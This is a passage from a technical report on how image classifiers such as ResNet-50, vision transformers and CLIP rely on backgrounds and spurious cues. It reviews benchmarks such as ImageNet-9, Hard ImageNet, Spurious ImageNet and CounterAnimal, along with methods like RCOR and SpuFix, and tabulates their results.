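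| Only-BG-T | Covered with repeated strips of the background | Unchanged |
| No-FG | Black silhouette | Unchanged |
| Only-FG | Unchanged | Black |
| Mixed-Same | Unchanged | From a random image of the same class |
| Mixed-Rand | Unchanged | From a random image of a random class |
| Mixed-Next | Unchanged | From a random image of the next class in a fixed order |

Xiao and colleagues used broad classes because too few ImageNet images have bounding boxes to test every original class. The broad classes also make many label errors harmless. For example, a domestic ferret mislabelled "black-footed ferret" is still correctly classed as a carnivore.

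A classifier trained on ImageNet chooses among 1,000 classes, so its output has to be converted to one of the nine broad classes. *Decomposition of Evidence, Contradiction, and Fragility in Perturbation Responses* (2026) does this by adding up the probabilities of all the ImageNet classes within each broad class. This rule slightly favours the larger broad classes. If a model spread its probability evenly, its answer would be "dog", which contains 116 of the 370 ImageNet classes covered by the nine. Another rule takes the most probable ImageNet class and counts the answer as wrong if that class lies outside the nine. The two rules can give different scores, so researchers should report which one they used.

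### Calculating the background gap

The background gap compares two of the altered versions:

background gap = accuracy on Mixed-Same − accuracy on Mixed-Rand

Xiao and colleagues tested two copies of ResNet-50. They trained one to recognize ImageNet's 1,000 classes and the other to recognize only the nine broad classes, using all the ImageNet images in those nine.

| Training | Original | Mixed-Same | Mixed-Rand | Background gap |
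|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet's 1,000 classes | 96.2% | 82.3% | 76.3% | 6.0 points |
| The nine broad classes | 96.3% | 89.9% | 75.6% | 14.3 points |

The two copies are almost equally accurate on the original images, but the gap is more than twice as large for the copy trained on nine classes. Xiao and colleagues could not fully explain this. They suspected that a network has to rely more on the object to tell apart 1,000 classes, since two species of bird may live in the same trees. But when they trained networks on the same images divided into 144 classes instead of nine, the gap shrank by only 2.3 points, to 13.3. Changing the number of training images made almost no difference in that experiment.

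The drop in score from the original photographs to Mixed-Rand partly reflects the pasting itself. For the ImageNet-trained network the drop is 19.9 points, and 13.9 points of it already occur when the object moves to a different background of its own class. Some of that 13.9-point loss has nothing to do with what the background shows, because a pasted object has rough edges and may carry traces of its old surroundings.

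The size of the cut-out can also reveal the class. When Xiao and colleagues trained a network on objects on a black background, it classified about 23% of the background-only images correctly, compared with 11% for guessing. They attribute this to the size of the area where the object had been. Mixed-Same and Mixed-Rand show the same objects at the same size, with the same rough edges, so subtracting one score from the other largely cancels these effects.

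The gap probably understates how much a network uses the background. "Vehicle" covers locomotives as well as cars, so a locomotive on a motorway can count as having a background of its own class. Mixed-Rand draws backgrounds from all nine classes, so about one in nine still matches the object's class. If every Mixed-Rand background came from a different class, the gap would grow from 6.0 points to about 6.8.

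With 4,050 test images, small differences between gaps can easily arise by chance. Suppose that moving from a same-class to a random background turns 10% of a network's answers from right to wrong and 4% from wrong to right. The gap is 6 points and its standard error is about 0.6, so another set of images could easily give 5 or 7. This calculation compares the network's answers for the same object on the two backgrounds. *Inference Dynamics* (2026) makes the comparison strict by matching images by object identifier and discarding pairs in which the object's position differs.

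### What a network can learn from backgrounds alone

Networks can also learn to classify images with the object missing. Xiao and colleagues trained networks on each of the background-only versions and tested them on the original photographs. The networks were right 40 to 50% of the time, about four times the rate expected by chance.

These results show how much information the backgrounds contain, not how much of it an ordinary classifier uses. The ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet gets only 17.8% on Only-BG-T. The one trained on whole images of the nine classes gets 43.6%, about as much as networks trained only on backgrounds.

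Zhu, Xie and Yuille (2016), in *Object Recognition with and without Objects*, had already run a similar experiment on all 1,000 classes. They blacked out the objects' bounding boxes and trained AlexNet, an early and influential neural network, on 289,031 of the resulting images. It classified 14.4% of the blacked-out validation images correctly, compared with 0.1% for guessing. An AlexNet trained on ordinary photographs classified 3.8% of the same images correctly. It had not been trained on images with large black rectangles, which may have lowered its score.

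Zhu and colleagues also compared AlexNet with people. They merged the 1,000 classes into 127 and gave volunteers 256 images. Each volunteer spent about two minutes on each image.

| What the image showed | AlexNet | People |
|---|---|---|
| Object only | 75.3% | 81.3% |
| Background only | 41.7% | 18.4% |

People did better than the network with objects and far worse with backgrounds. The background comparison favours the network, which had trained on hundreds of thousands of blacked-out pictures and could learn what the shape of a black rectangle indicated. People's lead on objects is also uncertain, at about 15 of the 256 images with a standard error of about 2.4 percentage points. Still, the 23-point difference on backgrounds is too large to be sampling error, and it suggests that ImageNet's backgrounds contain regularities that people do not normally use.

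### How often the background decides the answer

Xiao and colleagues found that a network classified about 35% of the photographs correctly in their original form but wrongly in Mixed-Rand. They describe these as images that require their background. In only about 3% of the photographs did the original background lead the network to a wrong answer that it otherwise avoided.

The 35% figure does not control for the effect of pasting a foreground onto a new background. The network behind it, trained on ImageNet-9's roughly 45,000 training images, scores 86.0% on Original, 73.8% on Mixed-Same and 53.6% on Mixed-Rand. More than a third of the total drop therefore occurs on Mixed-Same, where the background still comes from the correct class. The network is also fairly weak, dropping 32.4 points from Original to Mixed-Rand, compared with 19.9 for the ImageNet-trained ResNet-50.

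Random backgrounds measure a network's average performance. To test the worst case, Xiao and colleagues tried many backgrounds with each object and checked whether any made the network answer with the background's class. They found such a background for 87.5% of objects (rounded to 88% in the abstract of the 2021 published version). Some backgrounds misled the network much more often than others. The most effective background from an insect photograph made a network answer "insect" for 52% of non-insect objects.

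The 87.5% figure could arise even if a new background rarely causes an error, because with enough attempts at least one error becomes almost certain. If each background had a 0.2% chance of causing an error and the attempts were independent, trying a thousand backgrounds would produce at least one error for about 86% of objects. The result is most relevant where someone could choose the background deliberately, or where a system sees so many scenes that it will encounter the backgrounds that cause errors.

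Searching for each network's worst background also gives every network a different test, so the scores are not comparable. Li (2026), in *A Hard Background Pairing Transfers across Classifiers and Images*, looked for one difficult set of backgrounds that could be used for every network. He took eight kinds of object and eight kinds of background from COCO, and defined a pairing as a rule that gives each kind of object a different kind of background, such as trucks on the sea. There are 40,320 possible pairings.

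Li divided 40 ImageNet classifiers into two halves of similar accuracy. He used one half to find the hardest pairing of objects and backgrounds, and tested the other half on photographs he had not used to choose it. To control for the effect of pasting, he put each object back onto its own background and excluded classifiers whose number of correct answers changed by more than 8 out of 800. Fourteen of the 20 test classifiers remained. Their accuracy averaged 50.3% on random pairings and 43.7% on the hardest one, a drop of 6.6 points. The drop was almost the same when he included all 20.

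Most of this drop came from a few combinations, mainly aeroplanes on buildings and trucks on the sea. When Li removed those two objects and two backgrounds, the hardest remaining pairing lowered accuracy by only 3.0 points. For the classifiers used to choose the pairing, accuracy on aeroplanes was 51 points lower on a building background than on plain grey, but only 6 points lower on sky. No background lowered accuracy on dogs by more than about 2 points. Li also adds up class probabilities. Since "dog" covers more than a hundred ImageNet classes, this may make it the default answer when no class has a high probability.

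Objects can be hard to recognise even against common backgrounds. Buildings appear in 37% of COCO's aeroplane photographs and the sea in only 2% of its truck photographs, yet classifiers had difficulty with both combinations. Aeroplanes may have been hard to recognise against buildings because Li's building backgrounds are crops almost entirely filled by a building, which look little like an airport with a terminal in the distance. *How Far Is Too Far?* (2026) controlled the backgrounds more finely and found a more regular pattern, with recognition declining steadily as the background became less related in meaning to the object.

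In the invented example at the start of this report, unusual backgrounds reversed the ranking of models A and B. Li looked for such reversals among 79 pairs of classifiers in which one was reliably better across all combinations, and found none that met his criterion. His backgrounds lowered the scores but did not reliably change which classifier in a pair scored higher.

### Why better classifiers use backgrounds more and depend on them less

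Among the ImageNet-trained networks that Xiao and colleagues tested, those with higher ImageNet accuracy tended to classify images better from the background alone and to have a smaller background gap.

| ImageNet accuracy | Accuracy on Only-BG-T | Background gap |
|---|---|---|
| 67.9% | 15.7% | 13.6 points |
| 77.2% | 11.9% | 11.9 points |
| 77.6% | 17.8% | 6.0 points |
| 78.5% | 20.7% | 8.7 points |
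| 80.0% | 20.6% | 7.8 points |

A network can extract more from the background and still give it less influence over the answer, so these trends are compatible. For example, two networks might classify a picture of a bird pasted in front of an aquarium by simply adding up scores for each class. The weaker network gives the bird's shape 2 points for "bird" and the aquarium 3 points for "fish", so it answers "fish". The stronger network gives the shape 8 points for "bird" and the aquarium 4 points for "fish", so it answers "bird". If the bird were removed, the stronger network would be more confident than the weaker one that the picture shows a fish.

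The table has only five networks, and the trends are loose. EfficientNet-B0 has nearly the same ImageNet accuracy as ResNet-50 but twice the gap. Li's results support the second trend with a larger and newer collection of classifiers, with ImageNet accuracies from 63% to 89%. The less accurate a classifier was on ImageNet, the more it tended to lose on the hardest pairing, with a rank correlation of −0.80 on the new photographs (−1 would be a perfect inverse order).

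Training data may matter as well. In Li's test, classifiers trained only on ImageNet lost 7.2 points, while the five trained on additional data lost 4.6. With so few classifiers, the effect of the extra data is hard to separate from that of other differences between them.

### Background gaps of recent models

*Two-stage Vision Transformers and Hard Masking offer Robust Object Representations* (Aniraj, Dantas and colleagues, 2025) lists background gaps for newer classifiers. *LeVLJEPA* (2026) gives accuracies for three models trained on images and their captions, and the gap can be calculated from these by subtraction. ViT-B and ViT-L are medium-sized and large vision transformers, which process an image as a grid of small patches. DINOv2 is a method of training on images without labels.

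| Model | Accuracy on Mixed-Rand | Background gap |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, supervised | 84.6% | 5.4 points |
| ResNet-152, supervised | 87.4% | 4.7 points |
| ViT-B, supervised | 87.9% | 4.6 points |
| ViT-L, supervised | 89.4% | 3.6 points |
| ViT-B, DINOv2 | 87.1% | 6.0 points |
| ViT-L, DINOv2 | 90.2% | 5.3 points |
| ViT-B, trained on captions with CLIP's method | 77.3% | 12.1 points |
| ViT-B, trained on captions with SigLIP's method | 78.4% | 11.1 points |
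| ViT-B, trained on captions with LeVLJEPA's method | 79.8% | 11.3 points |

With newer training, ResNet-50 correctly classifies 84.6% of images with random backgrounds, up from 76.3% in 2020, but its gap has hardly changed. The larger supervised models have smaller gaps. DINOv2's gaps are 1.4 and 1.7 percentage points larger than those of supervised transformers of the same size, so training on many unlabelled images does not by itself reduce reliance on backgrounds.

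A model with a smaller gap is not always more dependable. DINOv2's ViT-L has a larger gap than the supervised ViT-L, even though it is slightly more accurate on random backgrounds, because its lead is greater when the background fits. A network that guessed at random would have no gap. Reports of a background gap should therefore include both accuracies.

The last three models are not directly comparable with the others. *LeVLJEPA* kept the trained models fixed and fitted only a simple classifier on top, using original images of the nine broad classes. As with Xiao and colleagues' ResNet-50, learning just these nine classes probably encourages the use of backgrounds. The table therefore does not show that learning from captions doubles a model's reliance on backgrounds.

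The choice of control can also change which model looks best. *LeVLJEPA* measures the drop from Original to Mixed-Rand, which is 17.2 points for its own method, 18.1 for SigLIP's and 18.7 for CLIP's, and concludes that its method is the least sensitive to backgrounds. SigLIP's method has the smallest background gap, but its lead of 0.2 points is only about eight test images. The new method's smaller drop from Original to Mixed-Rand is partly because it loses less accuracy when the background is swapped for another of the same class, a change that includes the effects of pasting.

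Multimodal language models need separate tests because they answer in words. *Contextual inference from single objects in Vision-Language models* (2026) compared whole scenes with pictures in which only one object remained visible. LLaVA named 62% of the objects correctly in whole scenes and 71% when only the object was visible. In contrast, the background helped InternVL, a model of the same general type.

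### Adding noise instead of changing the background

In *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity*, Moayeri, Pope and colleagues (2022) added random noise to images instead of pasting. They had workers outline the objects in about 26,000 images from 20 ImageNet classes, and merged the classes into ten to make a dataset called RIVAL10. They then added the noise either to the object's pixels or to all the others, at seven strengths, and compared how much accuracy fell.

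If noise on the object does more damage than noise on the background, the model relies more on the object. Moayeri and colleagues express this as relative foreground sensitivity (RFS):

RFS = (a_bg − a_fg) ÷ (2 × min(ā, 1 − ā))

Here a_bg is the accuracy with a noisy background, a_fg is the accuracy with a noisy object, and ā is the mean of the two. The denominator is the largest difference possible at that mean. If a model scores 80% with noisy backgrounds and 60% with noisy objects, the mean is 70%. The difference could then be at most 60 points (100% against 40%), so the RFS is 20 ÷ 60, or 0.33. A value of 1 means the model depends on the object as much as the measure allows, and a negative value means background noise lowers accuracy more than object noise does.

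The models' average values were positive, but training made a large difference:

- **Adversarial training** teaches a network to resist tiny, deliberately misleading changes to its input. ResNets trained in this way had the lowest RFS. Xiao and colleagues had also found that this kind of training did not reduce the background gap.
- **Contrastive training** teaches a network to tell matching pairs from non-matching ones, as CLIP does with images and captions. It generally lowered RFS too.
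- **Vision transformers** became relatively more sensitive to the object as the noise increased, while ResNets stayed about the same.

The values also depended on the kind of object. They were low for ships and birds across models of similar size, and for some of these images, noise in the background hurt classification more than noise on the object.

Adding noise to the background keeps the object in its original picture at its original size, without creating a mismatched scene. But the background remains recognisable; a noisy sea, for example, still looks like sea. The test therefore shows what happens when a background cue becomes harder to read, whereas ImageNet-9 shows what happens when the cue points to the wrong class. Noise may also disturb a network's processing of the whole image, including the clean object. For these reasons, RFS cannot be converted into a background gap, and a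 model could do well on one measure and badly on the other.

### Is using the background a fault?

The main objection to these tests is that people use backgrounds too. A blurred shape beside a keyboard is probably a computer mouse, and ignoring the keyboard would be unreasonable. Janouskova, Gavrus and Matas (2025), in *Robust Context-Aware Object Recognition*, argue that researchers too readily dismiss such regularities as spurious. In one of their examples, the surroundings help to identify a spectacled bear whose facial markings are partly hidden. But in another, a cheetah is photographed after a snowfall in South Africa, and the snow wrongly suggests a snow leopard.

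Both examples can follow from the same sensible rule of probability. Suppose that snow leopards are 200 times as common as cheetahs in photographs taken in snow. If a blurred animal, judged by its appearance alone, is five times as likely to be a cheetah as a snow leopard, the combined odds of a cheetah are 5 to 200, and "snow leopard" is the better answer. If a clear view makes a cheetah 10,000 times as likely, the odds become 10,000 to 200, or 50 to 1. The snow should therefore influence the answer when the animal is hard to see, but hardly at all when it is clear. Multiplying the odds in this way assumes that a species looks the same on every background.

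A background gap above zero does not prove that a classifier is faulty. Some objects in any test are hard to recognise, and even an ideal classifier would do better on those with a fitting background. Mixed-Rand also deliberately breaks the link between objects and scenes, so it penalises a classifier for using knowledge that is correct for ordinary photographs.

The gaps probably reflect more than sensible use of context, though. Xiao and colleagues note that people can recognise the object in most ImageNet images, and they removed the worst cut-outs from their test set. The comparison by Zhu and colleagues also suggests that networks use backgrounds more than people do, with the reservations already mentioned. ResNet-50's gap varies from 6.0 to 14.3 points depending on how it was trained, although the objects are equally clear in both cases, so at least the larger gap must include some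 avoidable reliance on the background.

Whether that reliance is acceptable depends on where people will use the classifier. Fungi, for example, grow in particular habitats. When Janouskova and colleagues cropped photographs of fungi to the specimen and retrained a classifier on the crops, its accuracy fell from 47.6% to 45.0%, probably because it had lost useful evidence about the habitat. Someone sorting photographs from the same forests would want to keep that evidence. A driver-assistance system, however, must recognise a cow even on a motorway.

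### Training on random backgrounds

A direct way to reduce the reliance is to train on images in which the background gives no information about the class. Xiao and colleagues did this with the training version of Mixed-Rand and compared the result with a network trained on the same number of original images:

| Test images | Trained on Original | Trained on Mixed-Rand |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 86.0% | 73.2% |
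| Mixed-Same | 73.8% | 71.3% |
| Mixed-Rand | 53.6% | 71.5% |
| Mixed-Next | 48.8% | 71.1% |

Training with random backgrounds reduced the gap from 20.2 points to practically zero and raised accuracy on Mixed-Rand by 18 points, but it lowered accuracy on ordinary photographs by 12.7 points.

Whether training on random backgrounds is worthwhile depends on how often backgrounds will be unusual. If Original represents usual backgrounds and Mixed-Rand represents unusual ones, the network trained on random backgrounds is better overall only when more than about 41% of images have unusual backgrounds. But the network trained on original photographs was not trained on pasted objects, which lowers its Mixed-Rand score. If Mixed-Same represents usual backgrounds instead, all the test images contain pasted objects, and the threshold falls to about 12%. Both networks were trained on only about 45,000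 images, so neither figure is a good guide for present-day models.

Networks readily pick up regularities in the background, including wrong associations between background and class. Xiao and colleagues trained a network on Mixed-Next, where the objects in each class appear on backgrounds from the next class. It scored 78.1% on new Mixed-Next images but only 48.5% on Mixed-Same, where the backgrounds match the object's class.

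Newer methods produce more natural training images. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026) uses a detector to find the object and an image generator to fill the hole left by removing it. It then pastes objects onto randomly chosen filled backgrounds, which removes the association between background and class from the training images without requiring hand-drawn outlines. This also removes any useful information in that association, and Janouskova and colleagues object to losing such information.

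### Recognising the object first

Another approach, used by Aniraj and colleagues, is to locate the object before classifying it, with two networks in sequence. The first takes the whole image and selects the regions that belong to the object, and the second receives only those regions. Their medium-sized transformer has a background gap of 2.4 points, the smallest in their comparison, and scores 91.1% on Mixed-Rand. It scores 97.5% on the original images, slightly below the 98.1% of DINOv2's transformer of the same size. The background can still affect the classification by influencing which regions are selected. In a test with cats and dogs, one version of the method treated indoor surroundings as part of the object.

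Janouskova and colleagues keep the background but limit its influence. Their method, RCOR, works as follows:

1. A detector, OWLv2, proposes boxes without naming what is in them, and gives each box a score w for how much its contents look like a complete object.
2. A classifier names the contents of each box and gives its confidence p. RCOR keeps the box with the highest w × p.
3. The same classifier names the whole image. RCOR multiplies this confidence by the highest w of any box.
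4. The answer with the larger product wins.

In one of the paper's examples, CLIP was 99% confident that a cropped object was an apple and 89% confident that the whole picture showed a tennis ball. RCOR correctly chose "apple". In another, CLIP was 46% confident that the crop was a plug and 80% confident that the whole picture showed a car, and RCOR correctly chose "car".

The next table gives results for ConvNeXt, a supervised classifier, without retraining. CounterAnimal contains photographs of animals on common and rare backgrounds, ObjectNet shows objects in unusual places and positions, and ImageNet-A consists of photographs that earlier classifiers got wrong. Hard ImageNet contains ImageNet images whose classes are strongly associated with their backgrounds.

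| Test images | Whole image | Fixed central crop | Object only | RCOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet validation | 82.4% | 82.9% | 82.2% | 83.4% |
| CounterAnimal, common backgrounds | 87.3% | 89.7% | 89.2% | 90.0% |
| CounterAnimal, rare backgrounds | 71.6% | 76.7% | 77.6% | 77.7% |
| ObjectNet | 25.7% | 37.5% | 39.3% | 37.9% |
| ImageNet-A | 10.4% | 13.8% | 30.0% | 25.6% |
| Hard ImageNet | 81.3% | 81.3% | 76.4% | 81.3% |

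RCOR scores higher than using the whole image on every set except Hard ImageNet, where the two are equal. Using the object alone scores higher than RCOR on ObjectNet and ImageNet-A, but almost 5 points lower on Hard ImageNet. Combining object and background loses a little where backgrounds mislead, but keeps most of their benefit elsewhere.

However, much of the improvement does not require finding the object. On ObjectNet, cutting off the edges of every picture raises accuracy from 25.7% to 37.5%, nearly as much as RCOR does. Cropping removes some background, but it also makes the object larger, which helps a classifier for other reasons. ImageNet-A provides better evidence for RCOR, which adds 15.3 points there, while a central crop adds only 3.4. Janouskova and colleagues acknowledge that part of the gain on ordinary images may come from combining two predictions, which often improves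 accuracy by itself.

SigLIP2 depends more on context. Its accuracy on the ImageNet validation set falls from 82.1% to 77.2% when the model is given only the object, and RCOR raises it to 82.4%. On CounterAnimal's rare backgrounds, RCOR raises accuracy from 82.4% to 84.3%.

On Hard ImageNet, SigLIP2's accuracy falls by 1.3 points with RCOR because the detector often selects the wrong part of the image. When Janouskova and colleagues gave the detector the correct class, accuracy on this set rose above the whole-image score. A real system cannot be given the class, because that is what it has to predict.

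## Finding the irrelevant cues behind individual classes

A background gap of 6 points could mean that every class depends a little on its background, or that a few classes depend on it almost entirely. ImageNet-9 can't show which, because it merges 370 classes into nine. It also tests only backgrounds, but a classifier might rely on a hand, a bird feeder or a watermark. Researchers looking for the cues behind individual classes have mostly used ordinary photographs instead of composite images.

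### Asking people what a network responds to

Nobody can list in advance everything that tends to appear with 1,000 kinds of object, so Singla and Feizi (2021), in *Salient ImageNet*, started from a trained network. Just before giving its answer, ResNet-50 reduces an image to 2,048 numbers, called features, and computes each class's score as a weighted sum of them. Singla and Feizi used an adversarially trained ResNet-50, because its features tend to correspond to things people can recognise, such as water or a bird's head. They worked in three steps:

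1. For each class, they multiplied each feature's average value by its weight in the class's score, and kept the five features with the largest products.
2. They showed five Mechanical Turk workers the five images in which a feature was strongest, with heatmaps of the regions responsible and copies of the images altered to exaggerate the feature.
3. The workers decided whether the feature belonged to the main object, a separate object or the background. If most of them chose a separate object or the background, the feature counted as spurious.

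Across 232 classes, the workers judged 160 of 1,160 features spurious, and 93 classes had at least one spurious feature. Singla and Feizi then took the 65 training images in which each feature was strongest and added noise to the region it came from. An ordinary ResNet-50 was right on 95.4% of the images for "drake", a male duck. Noise on any of the spurious regions, such as the water, lowered its accuracy by at least 41.5 points, while noise on parts of the duck lowered it by at most 4.6. Averaged over all the classes, noise on the objects and noise on the spurious regions lowered accuracy by about the same amount, so a class like "drake" can't be identified from the average.

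The results depend on what people count as part of an object. Singla and Feizi define a core feature as one that is always part of the object. By this definition, dogs are not part of a dog sled, though a sled with no visible dogs is arguably just a sled. They acknowledge that heatmaps can't reveal cues with no specific location in the image, such as a person's gender. Five features per class may also be too few, since the fourth and fifth were spurious more often than the first three.

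### Hiding the object in 15 difficult classes

*Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* (Singla, Moayeri and Feizi, 2022) extended the annotations to all 1,000 classes. Workers judged all five features spurious in 15 classes: dog sled, howler monkey, seat belt, ski, sunglasses, swimming cap, balance beam, horizontal bar, patio, hockey puck, miniskirt, space bar, volleyball, baseball player and snorkel. *Hard ImageNet* (Moayeri, Singla and Feizi, 2022) provides workers' outlines of the objects in these classes for 19,097 training images and 750 validation images. The outlines make it possible to hide an object and test whether a classifier still gives its label.

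The tests covered ResNet-50 and DeiT, a small vision transformer. For the results below, each model's final layer was retrained to choose among the 15 classes, so random guessing would score 6.7%.

| Object | ResNet-50 | DeiT |
|---|---|---|
| Visible | 94.3% | 96.8% |
| Grey silhouette | 75.9% | 84.2% |
| Grey box | 69.4% | 80.5% |
| Covered with neighbouring background | 67.4% | 81.2% |

These figures exaggerate the problem because the retrained models had only 15 classes to choose from, and among those, a picture of dogs pulling something hidden could hardly be anything but a dog sled. But the original DeiT, which chooses among 1,000 classes and could have labeled the dogs instead, still gave the hidden object's label more than half the time, several times its rate for the more typical objects in RIVAL10, the set of outlined images used in the earlier noise tests. Both retrained models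 also had negative relative foreground sensitivity (−0.18 for ResNet-50 and −0.19 for DeiT), meaning that noise on the background reduced their accuracy more than noise on the object.

The benchmark encourages this behaviour because the standard crop sometimes removes a Hard ImageNet object completely, and a model can then match the label only by guessing from the surroundings.

Moayeri, Singla and Feizi tried to weaken the cues by retraining ResNet-50's final layer on equal numbers of images with strong and weak cues while adding noise to the backgrounds. Accuracy on images with a grey box over the object fell from 69.4% to 63.6%, still far above guessing, and accuracy on whole images fell by 3 points.

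### Photographs of the cue alone

Covering an object with a grey silhouette still shows its shape, and covering it with a grey box can hide much of the scene. *Spurious Features Everywhere* (Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues, 2022) avoids both problems by looking for real photographs that contain the cue but not the object. The paper calls a cue harmful if it alone is enough to produce the label, as when a network labels a photograph of a feeder with no bird "hummingbird". Validation images rarely reveal such errors, because each is supposed to show an object from some class.

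Neuhaus and colleagues found the cues as follows:

1. They computed how much each feature of an adversarially trained ResNet-50 contributed to a class's score in each of the class's training images. They then applied principal component analysis, which finds the main ways in which a set of numbers varies. A component often corresponds to a subgroup of the images, such as hummingbirds at feeders.
2. For each component, they altered a plain grey image to make the component as strong as possible. They kept the ten components whose altered images the network most confidently assigned to the class.
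3. A researcher looked at each altered image, the five training images in which the component was strongest, and their heatmaps. If all of these pointed to something other than the object, the component counted as spurious. This took about 45 seconds per class.
4. A second person checked the results, which left 322 cues in 233 classes.

Spurious ImageNet is a test set built from 100 of these cues, with 75 photographs per cue selected from the nine million in OpenImages. For each photograph, two people had to agree that the cue was present and the object absent, and at least two of four classifiers had to give the class's label anyway. In the paper's examples, classifiers label graffiti as "freight car", eucalyptus leaves as "koala", and bees on a feeder as "hummingbird", although "bee" is an ImageNet class. About 30% of the hummingbird training images show all or part of a feeder.

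The score for each class is the chance that the model assigns that class a higher probability on a random validation image of the class than on a random cue-only photograph. A perfect score is 1, and 0.5 means that the model does no better than chance at separating the two. The table gives averages over the 100 classes. ImageNet-21k is the full ImageNet database, and SpuFix is a correction explained below.

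| Model | Extra training images | ImageNet accuracy | Score | Score with SpuFix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, adversarially trained | None | 57.4% | 0.630 | 0.763 |
| ConvNeXt-L | None | 84.8% | 0.803 | 0.819 |
| ViT-B | None | 81.1% | 0.850 | 0.859 |
| VOLO-D5 | None | 87.1% | 0.882 | 0.907 |
| ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet-21k | 87.0% | 0.910 | 0.913 |
| ViT-B | ImageNet-21k | 86.0% | 0.917 | 0.925 |
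| ViT-L, CLIP | LAION-2B | 88.2% | 0.912 | 0.914 |

ConvNeXt-L without extra data misranks the two kinds of photograph in about one pair in five. Training on ImageNet-21k halves this error rate, probably because the larger database has separate classes for some of the cues, including flags, bird feeders and eucalyptus. A smaller ConvNeXt and the adversarially trained ResNet-50 were among the four classifiers used to help choose the photographs, so their scores and those of similar networks are likely to be too low compared with the others.

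SpuFix removes a cue's contribution without retraining the network. A class's score is the sum of its components' contributions αₗ and a constant, so the correction subtracts the spurious ones whenever they are positive:

corrected score = original score − Σ max(αₗ, 0)

To apply SpuFix to a different network, Neuhaus and colleagues look for the direction in its features that varies most closely with each spurious component across the class's training images. Except for the two adversarially trained networks, no model they tested lost more than about 0.1 points of ImageNet accuracy, and they recommend SpuFix for any ImageNet classifier. The accuracy loss is small enough to support that recommendation, but accurate models also gain little. The test covers only cues that SpuFix was designed to remove, so it can't show whether a corrected network relies on others.

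### The watermark on cartons

Some cues have nothing to do with the scene. Many training images for "carton", ImageNet's class for cardboard boxes, have a watermark in Chinese characters across the middle that names a carton factory or its contact person. *Mark My Words* (2023) credits Anders and colleagues with discovering the connection between the watermark and the class. According to *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces* (2022), they used SpRAy, a method that groups the heatmaps of many images so that unusual patterns stand out. It showed that VGG16, an older network, often relied on the watermark when it classified an image as "carton".

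In *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023) measured the watermark's effect on the class "carton". None of the 50 validation images for "carton" has the watermark, and ResNet-50 classifies only 48% of them correctly, compared with 76.1% over all classes. They then added a transparent watermark, the Chinese word for "shortcut" repeated several times, to every validation image. ResNet-50's accuracy on cartons rose to 88%, while its accuracy over all classes fell to 49.4%. The added watermark's wording differed from that in the training images, so the network apparently responds to the presence of such a watermark rather than its wording.

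| Model | Accuracy without watermark | Change, all classes | Change, cartons |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, supervised | 76.1% | −26.7 points | +40 points |
| ViT-B, supervised | 75.9% | −8.7 points | +34 points |
| ViT-L, supervised | 79.6% | −6.2 points | +34 points |
| ViT-L, CLIP | 76.5% | −4.4 points | +12 points |
| ViT-H, CLIP | 77.9% | −3.6 points | +16 points |

CLIP models also did better on watermarked cartons, and Li and colleagues found such cartons in LAION, a web collection used to train some CLIP models. The carton column is based on 50 photographs, so CLIP's 12-point gain is a difference of six images.

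The drop in accuracy over all classes is a poor measure of how much a model relies on the watermark as a cue for cartons. Accuracy fell by 4.4 points for CLIP's ViT-L, but the average probability of "carton" rose by only 0.01 points, so almost none of the drop can come from images that the model now took for cartons. The watermark probably covered part of the object. For ResNet-50, the average probability of "carton" rose by 7.6 points, so the cue accounted for a large part of its drop.

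Reducing a network's reliance on one cue can increase its reliance on another. The watermark raised a ResNet-50's score on cartons by 40 points, but by 52 when the network was trained on images with altered textures, a common way to make networks rely more on shape.

Other classes besides "carton" have this kind of problem. *Sparse Visual Counterfactual Explanations in Image Space* (2022) used a program to alter photographs until a classifier changed its answer. To get "granny smith", the program added text resembling the watermark of iStockphoto, a picture agency whose images are common in that class. To get "white shark", it drew the bars of a diving cage.

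### Ranking a class's images by the strength of the cue

Wang, Moayeri and colleagues (2022), in *Spuriosity Rankings*, needed no new or altered photographs. They sorted each class's existing images by how strongly the cues appear, using the features that workers had judged spurious. These number 630 across 357 classes. An image's spuriosity is

spuriosity = (1 / |S|) × Σ (rᵢ − μᵢ) / σᵢ

S is the class's set of spurious features, rᵢ is the value of feature i in the image, and μᵢ and σᵢ are that feature's mean and standard deviation over the class. If water is the only spurious feature for "otter", an image whose water feature is two standard deviations above the class mean has a spuriosity of 2. Images of otters on land rank lowest.

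The spurious gap is the accuracy on the ten highest-ranked validation images of each class minus the accuracy on the ten lowest. Wang, Moayeri and colleagues tested 89 models, and all had a positive gap overall, generally between 10 and 30 points. The gap varied much more between classes than between models, and models tended to have large gaps in the same classes, with an average correlation of 0.69. The researchers conclude that a model's training data matters far more than its design.

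That may be right, but ten images from each end of a class's ranking is a small sample. If a model's true accuracy is 80% at the top and 60% at the bottom, the measured gap for that class has a standard error of 20 points. Averaging over 357 classes reduces this to about 1 point, so the overall gaps are reliable. Averaging over 89 models helps much less, because they are all tested on the same 20 images per class. If the ten lowest-ranked otter images happen to be blurred or half hidden, every model will do badly on them, and this would also produce large differences between classes and a high correlation between models.

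In 15.7% of the classes, models did worse when the cue was strong. For "car wheel", the cue was the body of the car, and accuracy was 54.2 points lower on the images where it was strongest. The car is prominent in these images, so many of the errors are probably valid answers, such as "sports car", that the original labels don't allow. In the five classes with the most negative gaps, ReaL lists several objects for 80% of the highest-ranked images and 8% of the lowest-ranked. A large negative gap is thus a useful sign of missing labels.

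The rankings can also be used to correct a model without retraining all of it. Wang, Moayeri and colleagues retrained only the final layer of five models on the 100 lowest-ranked training images of each class. This reduced the gap to less than 5 points and lowered validation accuracy by 1 to 3 points. Retraining on 100 random images per class did not close the gap.

### The same animals on common and uncommon backgrounds

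The tests so far mostly began with networks trained on ImageNet, and might miss cues that CLIP has learned from the web. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, built CounterAnimal to find these cues. They downloaded 300 to 800 recent photographs of each animal from iNaturalist, removed unclear ones and recorded the background of each by hand. They then ran a CLIP model on the photographs and kept the animals for which its accuracy differed by more than 5 points between backgrounds. For each of the 45 remaining animals, they put photographs with the highest-accuracy background in the common group (7,174 photographs in total) and those with the lowest-accuracy background in the uncommon group (5,926).

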